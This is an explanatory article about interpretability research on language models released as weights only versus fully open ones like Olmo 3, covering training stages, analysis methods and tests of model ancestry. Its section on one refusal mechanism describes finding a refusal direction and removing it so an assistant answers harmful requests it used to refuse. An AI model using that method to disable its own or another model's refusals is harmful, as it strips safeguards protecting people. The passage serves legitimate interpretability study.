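# Interpretability research on models released as weights only: what can be concluded and what cannot

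## What a weight-only release contains and how such models are made

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that store what it has learned and that training adjusts little by little. Interpretability researchers study these numbers, and the computation they produce, to try to work out why a model behaves as it does. The companies with the strongest models keep their weights private, so outside researchers mostly study models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's models.

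In a weight-only release, the developer lets anyone download the final weights but withholds the training data, the full training recipe and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle) wrote in November 2026 that researchers often have only the final weights, without the files they would need to understand how a model developed. Many interpretability questions concern this development, such as whether training on human preferences created the mechanism behind a refusal or made use of one that already existed. The final weights alone are not much help in answering them.

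A weight-only release contains the arrays of numbers that make up the model, a configuration file with the number of layers and their width, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens and, for an assistant, the template for formatting conversations. At the usual 16 bits per number, seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes. Many people use smaller copies, in which the numbers are rounded to fewer bits. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried a 7-billion-parameter model from a 4.16-gigabyte file, which is under five bits per number. This rounding is fine for chatting, but it shifts the internal states a little, so a study of those states should use the developer's own file or at least say that it didn't.

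### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer collects trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers, and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss at position t is −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is near zero when the model gives the true next token a probability close to 1 and grows as that probability falls. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, determines which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss.

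Ai2 published how much data and compute it used to train Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, roughly 47 days for the base model and 9 for everything after it. This cost an estimated $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. Few interpretability groups could repeat this training with different data to see how the model would change.

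Mid-training comes next, on selected data, often mathematics, code and text in the form of instructions. The term has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that adds specialised data while keeping some general text. They tested such a phase on small models of up to a billion parameters. In one run they mixed 20% code into the training text from about a tenth of the way through, and they compared it with a control run that continued on web text alone. After identical fine-tuning on Python, the largest model's loss was 1.888 with the code and 2.174 without it. A mathematics mix similarly helped with school mathematics problems, but a mix of general instructions had almost no effect. The same fine-tuning can therefore give quite different results depending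 on an earlier phase, which weight-only developers seldom describe in enough detail for anyone to take it into account.

Ai2 deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training, which is one reason to doubt that a base model is free of assistant training. For the 32B model, Ai2 did two mid-training runs in parallel and merged the results. Ai2 then trained Olmo 3 further on long documents.

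The result is the base model, which is the first file many weight-only developers publish. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If given a quiz question, it may well write more quiz questions. Some developers do not publish their base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that none was released for Qwen 3 32B, the model they most often compare with their own.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example responses. If another model wrote those responses, the procedure is a form of distillation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the SFT data of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning variant, consists of about 2.3 million worked solutions generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both come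 from developers that release only weights. Even a model with a completely public training set can therefore have habits that come from data nobody outside those companies has seen.

Preference training comes next. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), with the loss

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

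where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy from the start of the stage, σ the logistic function and β a constant that controls how hard the training pushes. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to where it started, by more than that of the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The model has no example responses to copy. The developer decides how long to train and can later extend the run. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the team resumed the 32B reinforcement learning run for another 21 days after the first release and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored more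 than 20 points higher on one test of instruction following.

The table follows the 7B Think model through the whole process.

| Stage | Training data in Olmo 3 7B Think | Usual file in a weight-only release | What Ai2 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | none | data mix, intermediate checkpoints |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | none | data mix, intermediate checkpoints |
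| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | base model, in many cases | data mix, checkpoints, base model |
| SFT | about 2.3 million examples | none | examples, checkpoint |
| DPO | about 200,000 pairs | none | pairs, checkpoint |
| RLVR | about 105,000 prompts | instruction-tuned model | prompts, final model |

The training process need not be a straight line, although a table makes it look like one. Ai2 also made Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues note that its SFT stage began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base. Someone with only the base and Instruct weights would naturally assume that Instruct was trained directly from the base, and could not learn otherwise from the two files.

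### How much developers publish

Releases can be sorted into three grades: weights only, weights with a described recipe, and fully open. The distinction between the first two is unclear because nearly every model comes with a page of facts about it.

Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba, is a recent case of weights only. Anyone can download the finished assistant, but its ancestry is hard to pin down. A user called wping opened a discussion on the model's download page under the title wping, in *Base model, PLEASE!!!*; the answer there was Qwen-3.5-27B-Base, a model from an earlier series. That is the word of users, and Qwen itself has not confirmed it in the thread. (The series is already ageing. By early December 2026 the developer was adding Qwen4 models to Qwen's *Collections* page.)

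Qwen 3's developer described how the model, released in 2025, was trained but kept the data private. The technical report gives the order of the training stages and the number of tokens, which let Ettinger and colleagues work out that Olmo 3 had trained on about a sixth as many. Readers of such a report learn that a stage took place and roughly what it was for, but have to rely on the developer's account for both.

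The term *fully open* has a reasonably settled meaning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the previous Olmo generation, describes open-weights models as only the final artifacts of a complex process. It reserves *fully open* for releases that also include the training data, the training code and a well-documented recipe. Research on how a model developed also needs intermediate checkpoints.

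Olmo 3 has all of this. For the base model, Ai2 released the mixes, which are the tokens used in each phase, and the larger pools it drew them from, which hold 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 2 trillion for mid-training and 640 billion for long documents. Anyone searching the data needs to distinguish the two, because the pools include documents that may never have been used in training, and the mixes may repeat a document several times. The release also has small samples of the mixes for experiments that need little compute. For post-training, it includes the SFT examples, the preference pairs and the reinforcement learning prompts, with a checkpoint after each stage. The code for training, deduplication, evaluation and removing test questions from the data is public, as are the training logs. Ai2 also released the RL-Zero models, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly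 from the base model so that researchers can study that method without SFT and DPO in between.

Researchers cannot search the training data of a weight-only model, but even when the data is available, it may not explain a model's behaviour. Willison asked the 32B Think model for a short biography of himself and got two false statements about his career. He then tried OlmoTrace, Ai2's tool for finding passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word, but the documents it found had nothing to do with him.

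Full openness is still rare among the models that get the most attention. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the open-source definition asks for. The exceptions mostly come from non-profit and public projects, and several are new:

- Apertus, from Swiss public institutions, comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters with its data, code and methods. The news listing on Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site dates version 1.5 to October 2026.
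- Marin is training a model with 535 billion parameters in public view, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, gave the plan as about three months and 18 trillion tokens, starting in August.
- Olmicro is a set of five small base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* appeared on November 30, 2026. Four-fifths of the layers are recurrent and have no ordinary attention, so methods that rely on attention patterns will not carry over unchanged.
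- Prelude 9B followed on December 2, from a European consortium. Its layout closely follows Qwen 3, which should make it a convenient partner for studies of Qwen.

The consortium describes Prelude as fully open from end to end, but the data for the last training phase is still to come, according to a footnote in OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement. That phase covered around two trillion of the ten trillion tokens, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). Researchers can already compare the checkpoints from before and after it, but they cannot yet examine the data from that phase. Olmicro and Prelude are also base models only, so Olmo 3 remains more useful for questions about post-training.

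### What the weights alone permit

Whatever else a developer releases, anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, record every intermediate value it computes, overwrite any of those values during the computation, calculate gradients and train the model further. An ordinary user of a private model can do little more than send text and read the reply.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. After each layer, every token has an activation vector h, typically with a few thousand entries. When the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", for example, "Tower" has one such vector after layer 10, another after layer 11, and so on.

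Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, given by a vector v. The simplest way to get a candidate direction for "this text is in French" is to average the activations over many French sentences and subtract the average over their English translations.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, it might estimate the probability that a sentence is French as σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and w and b are fitted to labelled sentences. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

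Steering goes further by replacing h with h + αv while the model is running, where α sets the strength. If adding the French direction makes the model continue an English prompt in French, then the direction influences the choice of language. Researchers can also run the opposite test, subtracting the part of h that lies along v and checking whether the model loses the ability to write French. A large α can ruin the output, so careful researchers try several strengths and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length.

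In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a model might complete the Eiffel Tower sentence with "Paris" and a matching sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher copies the vector at "Colosseum" after some layer into the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that vector carried the information about the city. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information travels.

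These methods mostly start from a concept that the researcher already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to look for concepts without naming them first. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum, h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, from a large stock of directions dᵢ. A penalty or a hard limit during its training keeps nearly all the strengths fᵢ at zero for any given token. The components are called latents, and many turn out to be interpretable: one might be active almost only on the names of bridges. The labels are a researcher's reading of examples, though, and the sum never rebuilds h exactly. An SAE also needs a great deal of text to run through the model, and for a weight-only model an outside researcher has to pick a substitute for the unknown original. (A crosscoder extends the same idea to two models at once.)

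Further training no longer needs much hardware. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, says in its *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* that 24 gigabytes of graphics memory is enough to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B if the weights are compressed to four bits and only a small set of added parameters is trained. Reinforcement learning can be done with the same amount of memory. Unsloth also recommends that at least 75% of the new examples contain reasoning, to preserve the model's ability to reason. This suggests that even a small amount of further training can damage abilities the model gained earlier.

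## Choosing a model: which claims need which files

Some claims about a model need files that a weight-only release leaves out, so it helps to write down the claim you hope to publish before choosing a model. In the table, X stands for the subject of the study, such as a behaviour or a direction.

| Claim | The least it requires | Does a weight-only release include it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model computes X this way" | the final weights | yes |
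| "X differs between base and assistant" | a matched pair: a base model and the assistant made from it | often, if the developer published the base |
| "Stage S produced X" | checkpoints from before and after the stage, or a rerun without it | no |
| "X formed at this point in training" | a series of checkpoints | no |
| "These examples caused X" | the training data | no |

These are minimum requirements. A researcher can have all these files and still reach a wrong conclusion, and claims about causes usually need some retraining as well.

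### One refusal mechanism, five claims

A researcher who wants to explain why an assistant refuses to help someone make poison can start with only the final weights. They run a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt. They then subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and scale the result to length 1, which gives a candidate direction r. To remove r from the model's activations, they replace each activation h with h − (r·h)r. If the assistant now answers new harmful requests that it used to refuse, and if adding r makes it refuse to give a pancake recipe, then its refusals depend on this direction. Random directions should have neither effect. Anyone can check the claim by downloading the same weights file.

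The next claim is that the mechanism differs between the base model and the assistant. To test this, the researcher repeats the experiment on the base model. A base model may not reply to a request at all, so the researcher can write the prompt as a transcript in which a refusal would be a natural next line. If adding r still produces no refusals in the base model, the two models differ in this respect. To attribute the difference to post-training, the researcher also has to know that the assistant was trained from this base, which is uncertain for Qwen3.8-27B.

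"Supervised fine-tuning produced the refusal mechanism" is a stronger claim. In a weight-only release, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning may all have taken place between the two published files, and the researcher can't separate their effects. With Olmo 3, the researcher can test the checkpoint from each stage. Suppose that removing r lowers the refusal rate by 5 points in the base model, by 70 points after SFT and by 75 after DPO. The jump at SFT is a stage contrast, a measured difference between neighbouring checkpoints, and is good evidence of when the mechanism appeared. But DPO might have created the same mechanism if SFT had not already done so. To find the stage effect, the difference SFT made to the final model, the researcher needs a second training run that skips SFT and keeps the later stages.

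The researcher might also want to know when the model began to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which could have happened during pretraining, long before the model refused anything. They would fit a probe at each of a series of checkpoints and look for the point where it starts to work. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precise the answer can be. Ai2 saved its small Olmicro models every 1,000 training steps, or every 5,000 in the long-context phase of the four smallest. Because the Olmicro release includes no assistant models, a study of it could find when the models began to distinguish harmful from harmless text, but not when refusals began.

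The last claim is that particular examples, such as a few thousand refusals in the SFT data, caused the mechanism. Searching the data can only identify candidates. Testing the claim requires retraining without those examples and checking whether r still controls refusal, with a control run that leaves out the same number of unrelated examples. Someone with only the weights can run a weaker test by fine-tuning the base model on their own refusal examples. If that creates a similar direction, examples of this kind can produce the mechanism, but it remains unknown whether the developer's examples did.

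### What researchers have used open weights for

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the best count of how researchers use downloadable models. It covers eight popular model families: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. The sample includes, for each family, up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of the 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, counting some more than once, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights.

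Of the 258 papers, about 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% (about 70 papers) examined its internals, 27% compressed a model, and 8% continued its pretraining. A paper could count in more than one category. For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 137 papers that used closed models. Nearly all of these only sent prompts and read the replies. Eight fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's paid service, which does not let researchers see the model's internals.

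None of the eight families has open pretraining data, so hardly any of these papers could have supported a claim about the original training, the kind in the bottom row of the table. We cannot tell from the study how much research this prevented. Its selection rules favoured models with many downloads and high benchmark scores, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they left out models that researchers choose for their data or checkpoints. A group that wanted to trace a behaviour to pretraining text would have used Pythia or an early Olmo, so its paper would not be in the sample.

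Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-2 account for 223 of the 258 papers. Working on one of these models has advantages, because other groups have already mapped parts of it and can check new results against their own.

### The case for a widely deployed model

The best reason to study a deployed model is that the results apply directly to something people use. If anyone can switch off refusals by deleting one direction, that is a practical problem in a model that thousands of companies run, but mainly a scientific result in one that only laboratories run.

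Usage is hard to measure from downloads, though, because one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times. Brand and Lambert (2026) compare downloads among models of similar size in *Latest open artifacts (#19)* and report that OpenAI's GPT-OSS is the most popular American weight-only model since Llama 3.1. Transparent models are also used outside laboratories. According to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, Nextcloud, an office and file-sharing platform that organisations host themselves, chose Olmo 3 for its fully open, self-hosted AI.

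Deployed models are also larger than fully open ones. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Apertus, with 70 billion, is among the largest recent fully open models, and the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, which was due to last until about November, could change this. At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so storing the weights alone would take nineteen 80-gigabyte H100 processors. Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so few interpretability groups have been using the extra size.

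The most convenient measure of capability is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Version 5, released in late October 2026, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 58. Among models whose weights were available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for the highest score, with 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot AI had not yet released its weights.

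Fully open models are harder to rank. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* grades models from 0 to 100 on their weights, licences, data and methods. Olmo 3, Apertus and K2 (from the Institute of Foundation Models) share the top score of 89, but none of them has a current Intelligence Index score. The most open model that has one is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scores 83 for openness and 14 for intelligence. It is not quite fully open, because NVIDIA releases much but not all of the data, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture. Still, comparing its 14 with 32 is the closest available to a current measurement, and the Olmo 3 models, which date from 2025, would probably score lower than Nemotron.

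The gap is much smaller between models of equal size. Willison quotes Ai2 as saying, when Olmo 3 came out, that it narrowed the gap to Qwen 3 32B. In a comparison with 37 other open base models, Ai2 found that the 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro matched strong models of about its size. Ai2 made both comparisons itself, but they suggest that a study small enough to run on one or two processors gives up less by using a transparent model than the headline scores imply.

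Weight-only models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3 the figure was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. Such estimates depend heavily on the tests used. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5, most of which uses private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12.

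The capability gap matters to interpretability because some behaviours appear only in more capable models. One of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 research tasks that a model carries out with a computer terminal. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 13%, and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested completed less than 10%. Researchers can't study how a model keeps track of a long experiment if the model fails near the start. Other behaviours depend on how a model was trained rather than its ability. If a developer trained its assistant to avoid a certain political topic, researchers need that assistant to study the behaviour.

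The available tools also matter when choosing a model. Google has published sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, which saves outside groups a lot of computing. Only some models, often older ones, have this advantage, and a new release may lack it. Brand and Lambert point out that Qwen 3.5 has a hybrid architecture that can be difficult for open-source tools to handle.

### The case for a transparent model

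A researcher can check whether a proposed cause is the real one if the model is transparent, but a weight-only model may come with only a few words about its training data, which are not enough to rule out an alternative explanation. According to GeekWire, when OpenAI released its open-weight models in August 2025, it gave details of their layers and parameters but said of the training data only that it had a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

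In July 2026, Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* made the broader argument that researchers need the data, code, checkpoints and training process to reproduce results and test claims about safety, and should not have to rely on a developer's assurances. Ai2 cites several studies that used Olmo and says that a fully open model was "essential" in all of them. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it makes Olmo and wrote the piece partly to influence American AI policy. The studies give mixed support to its claim.

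Ahsan and colleagues at Northeastern University looked for where Olmo represents a patient's gender. According to Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025), the model over-represented one gender when it wrote descriptions of patients with certain conditions. The team found the components responsible and edited them, which reversed the bias and changed the model's judgements about which patients were at risk of depression. This is good interpretability work, but it belongs in the top row of the table. Byron Wallace, one of the researchers, said they needed an open model to access the weights and activations. Llama or Qwen would have provided both.

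The study of drug names more plausibly needs open data. Many drug names end in a suffix that indicates the type of drug, such as -pril or -olol, so a model can guess what a drug does without knowing anything about that particular drug. Mo and colleagues replaced the suffix, the rest of the name or both with invented syllables, and measured how Olmo 3 7B Instruct's answers changed. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the answers for 12–18% of drugs seemed to depend on the suffix. For another 51–59%, the model showed little sign of knowing the particular drug.

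That much required only the finished model. But Mo and colleagues also searched Olmo's training data and found that the rarer a drug was, the more the answers relied on its suffix. Nobody outside Qwen's developer could search its training data in this way. The finding doesn't show that rarity is the cause, because rare drugs may differ from common ones in other ways. The direct test would be to train a model with more text about some of the rare drugs.

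Ai2's most persuasive example comes from Arb Research. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data, and 1% of its pretraining data, for test questions and close equivalents. The reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. Ai2 had been reporting scores on that test, and has since corrected the error. Before the correction, anyone who used ZebraLogic to compare Olmo's internals before and after reinforcement learning could have mistaken remembered answers for better reasoning. Any weight-only model could have the same problem, and outsiders would have no data to search.

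In one experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues also used Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, whose training data are private. They fine-tuned each model on a set in which about 4 examples in 10,000 were reworded test questions, and compared the result with a clean run from the same starting weights. Scores on other questions from the same test, which measures reasoning about short stories, were 10 to 11 percentage points higher after the contaminated run. Both runs shared the same earlier training data, so the comparison was valid even though those data are private. The study needed open data to find out how common contamination was, but could measure its effect without them.

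Olmo 3 Think's distilled training data limits its transparency. The larger objection is that when researchers establish a cause in Olmo, they have established it only for that model. If Qwen has the same mechanism for the same reason, researchers can study it more easily in Olmo and learn about both models. But the finding may not carry over at all if the mechanism depends on the details of one developer's data.

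Whether a finding carries over from one model to another probably depends on the mechanism. Something that every language model needs, such as keeping track of which noun a pronoun refers to, seems more likely to carry over than a style of refusal. For an important finding, it makes sense to establish the mechanism in the deployed model first, then repeat the experiment in an open family, where researchers can test what caused the mechanism.

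### A rule of choice for each claim

- For "the model computes X this way", use the model that the conclusion is meant to cover, which will often be a deployed one. Open training data is a bonus here. If the model is too large to run from the developer's own file, a smaller member of the same family is a reasonable substitute, as long as the paper claims nothing about the larger one.

- For "X differs between base and assistant", use a weight-only model only if the developer has published the base and says that the assistant came from it. Check this for the exact size, since Brand and Lambert note that only some of the Qwen 3.5 models came with a base. If the right base is missing, change models. The base of an earlier series is not a safe stand-in.

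- For "stage S produced X", use Olmo 3, and preferably the 7B model, because a rerun of one stage is cheaper there. A study that has to be about a weight-only model should claim only that X appeared somewhere between the base and the assistant.

- For "X formed at this point in training", use the smallest model that shows X at all and has checkpoints close enough together to date the change. Olmicro is the cheapest place to look for anything that forms in pretraining. Ai2 trained the smallest one in about a day on a single machine with eight processors, and the largest in about a week on sixteen such machines. A well-funded group could therefore repeat a whole run to see whether X forms at the same time again.

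- For "these examples caused X", use a fully open model with published data for every phase in which X could have arisen, and set aside money for a run without the examples. With a partial release such as Nemotron, finding an example shows that it was in the data, but failing to find one shows very little. If the model's data is private, fine-tune it on examples of the same kind and claim only that they can cause X.

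## Checking that a base and instruction-tuned pair is a true before and after

A matched pair can substitute for the missing checkpoints if the developer made the assistant from that exact base and the base had no earlier assistant training. Suppose a base refuses 40% of harmful requests and its assistant refuses 90%. If the developer made the assistant from a different checkpoint, part of the 50-point difference may come from training before post-training began. And if the base's training data included thousands of example refusals, its 40% refusal rate is not evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to refuse.

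### Finding the parent

A model's name doesn't reliably show which base it was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between models, used 21 checkpoints from seven lineages and lists the exact download name of each. The base of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. The SFT release of SmolLM2 lists a parent with an 8,000-token context, which is not the base that the study evaluated. This mismatch probably matters little for cooperation, but a researcher using the same pair to study how attention handles distant text could mistake the effect of long-context training for an effect of SFT.

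One base can also have several post-trained versions. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions, and follows the Think, Instruct and RL-Zero lines of training from the Olmo 3 7B base. Instruct went through the Think model's SFT stage first, so the training that separates it from the base includes long reasoning traces.

DeepSeek says that after pretraining DeepSeek-V4, it trained separate expert models for different domains, each with SFT and reinforcement learning. It then combined their abilities in a single model through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the experts assign to each token. DeepSeek published the base and the final model, so researchers can measure the total change between them. But each expert had its own SFT, so it makes little sense to ask what "the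 SFT stage" did to the final model. DeepSeek's description also doesn't specify whether the student started from the base or from one of the experts.

The two DeepSeek-V4 files also differ in precision. The base stores most of its weights in 8 bits, while the assistant stores a large part of its weights in 4 bits, so some of the difference in their activations may come from rounding. A sensible control is to round the corresponding base weights to 4 bits in the same way and measure how much the base's activations change.

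A distilled model can start from one model's weights and be trained on another model's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a Qwen3 model trained further on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. The right "before" is the Qwen3 model, because R1 contributed only training text.

Some base models are made by pruning, which removes parts of a larger model to make a smaller one. Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 from Llama 3.1 8B in this way. The 3B base and its instruction-tuned version can still be a matched pair, but a mechanism found in that base may have formed earlier, in the 8B model.

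OpenAI did not publish a base model for either gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b. Both had already gone through reinforcement learning when OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced them. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, then trained the smaller one on web text until it mostly stopped behaving like an assistant, and released the result as gpt-oss-20b-base. In VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Morris said he had recovered the base model's output distribution "with some error", but did not claim to have recovered its weights. His model still sometimes acted like a polite chatbot when the prompt looked like a conversation. Because Morris made his model from gpt-oss-20b, comparing the two measures the effect of his training rather than OpenAI's.

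Another option is to compare gpt-oss with a model from a different family. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the 20B model with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found a component, present only in gpt-oss, that controls its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. This comparison identifies a real difference between the models, but it cannot show which part of OpenAI's training created the component, because neither model is an earlier version of the other.

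### A statistical test of ancestry

When the developer's account is missing or doubtful, researchers can test whether two sets of weights have a common origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that relies on the fact that the hidden units in a neural network have no natural order. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a block of 14,336 hidden units, which can be shuffled along with their weights without changing the model's output.

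Developers start training from random weights. In two models with separate random starts, unit 500 in one has no reason to resemble unit 500 in the other more than it resembles unit 9,000. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, however, each unit is still in its old place and its weights have usually changed only a little. The test works as follows:

1. Take the same matrix of incoming weights from both models, in which each row belongs to one hidden unit.
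2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity. Let π(i) be the position of unit i's partner in the other model.
4. Calculate the rank correlation r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units. If every unit is paired with the one in its own position, r is 1. For a random pairing it is close to 0.
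5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high between unrelated models. Then combine the p-values from all the layers.

If the two models' random starting weights were independent, every pairing is equally likely, whatever text the models were later trained on. Two such models should therefore test as unrelated even if they were trained on identical data. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two copies of an Olmo model on the same dataset from different starting weights. At four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, the p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82.

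They also tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, yet the p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was too small for the computer to represent. The p-value for Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta trained separately, was 0.60. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of Llama 1, which is unrelated, than to those of its descendant Code Llama.

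This version needs two models of the same shape, and anyone can defeat it by shuffling the units. For harder cases, Zhu and colleagues pair the units twice, using two kinds of activation from the same block, and check whether the pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so it no longer hides the relationship. They used this method to work out which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into Llama 3.2 3B. The method does not give exact p-values, but its results behaved much like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs.

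Neither version of the test can distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. A tiny p-value for Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-27B-Base, the uncertain pair from the discussion on Qwen's download page, would show that they have a common origin. But the p-value would also be tiny if Qwen had trained the older base on trillions more tokens and made the assistant from the resulting unpublished model. The test also treats a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher if the distilled model started from its own random weights.

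*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to work out which checkpoint descends from which. It links the checkpoints whose weights are closest together, then uses a second score, also calculated from the weights, to choose the root of the tree. This could help choose between two published candidates for the parent. But the method can only arrange the checkpoints it is given, so it cannot rule out an unpublished one between them.

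*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) describes a fingerprint that takes less compute. It takes the square root of the sum of squared entries in each weight matrix, which gives one number per layer, and then measures how well two models' sequences of numbers correlate. On more than 110 pairs, the scores distinguished between pairs of unrelated models, pairs of different sizes from one series, and pairs with a shared base. The method would be useful for spotting a base from the wrong family, but it puts two assistants made from the same base in the same category as an assistant and the base it was made from.

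### Assistant training inside the base

A base model can be a poor "before" even if the assistant was trained from it. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-2B-Base as a "pre-trained only" model for research and fine-tuning, but the same page lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Qwen also says it trained the control tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, so that users could fine-tune the model more efficiently in the official chat format.

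The label may be a copying mistake. The page also advertises reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments", which presumably refers to the assistant, so Qwen may have used one text for both models. The sentence about control tokens is harder to dismiss because it is specifically about the base. A model normally learns to use a token from training text that contains it, so this base was probably trained on some text laid out as conversations. It is unclear how much, or whether any of it contained refusals.

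A user raised the contradiction on the 9B base model's discussion pages and asked Qwen whether the model had received any of eight kinds of training, from supervised fine-tuning to continued pretraining on chat and reasoning data. The user asked only for a general answer, but no reply appears. Without one, a study of Qwen3.5 can report that the released base already had a mechanism, but not that ordinary pretraining produced it.

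Researchers had a similar dispute in 2024. Many assumed that models learned to refuse only during fine-tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The team gave each model 100 harmful instructions and counted the replies containing standard openings such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, according to the post's summary, so the base models were responding to the harm in some way. In Qwen and Gemma, one direction controlled refusals before and after fine-tuning, and the team concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

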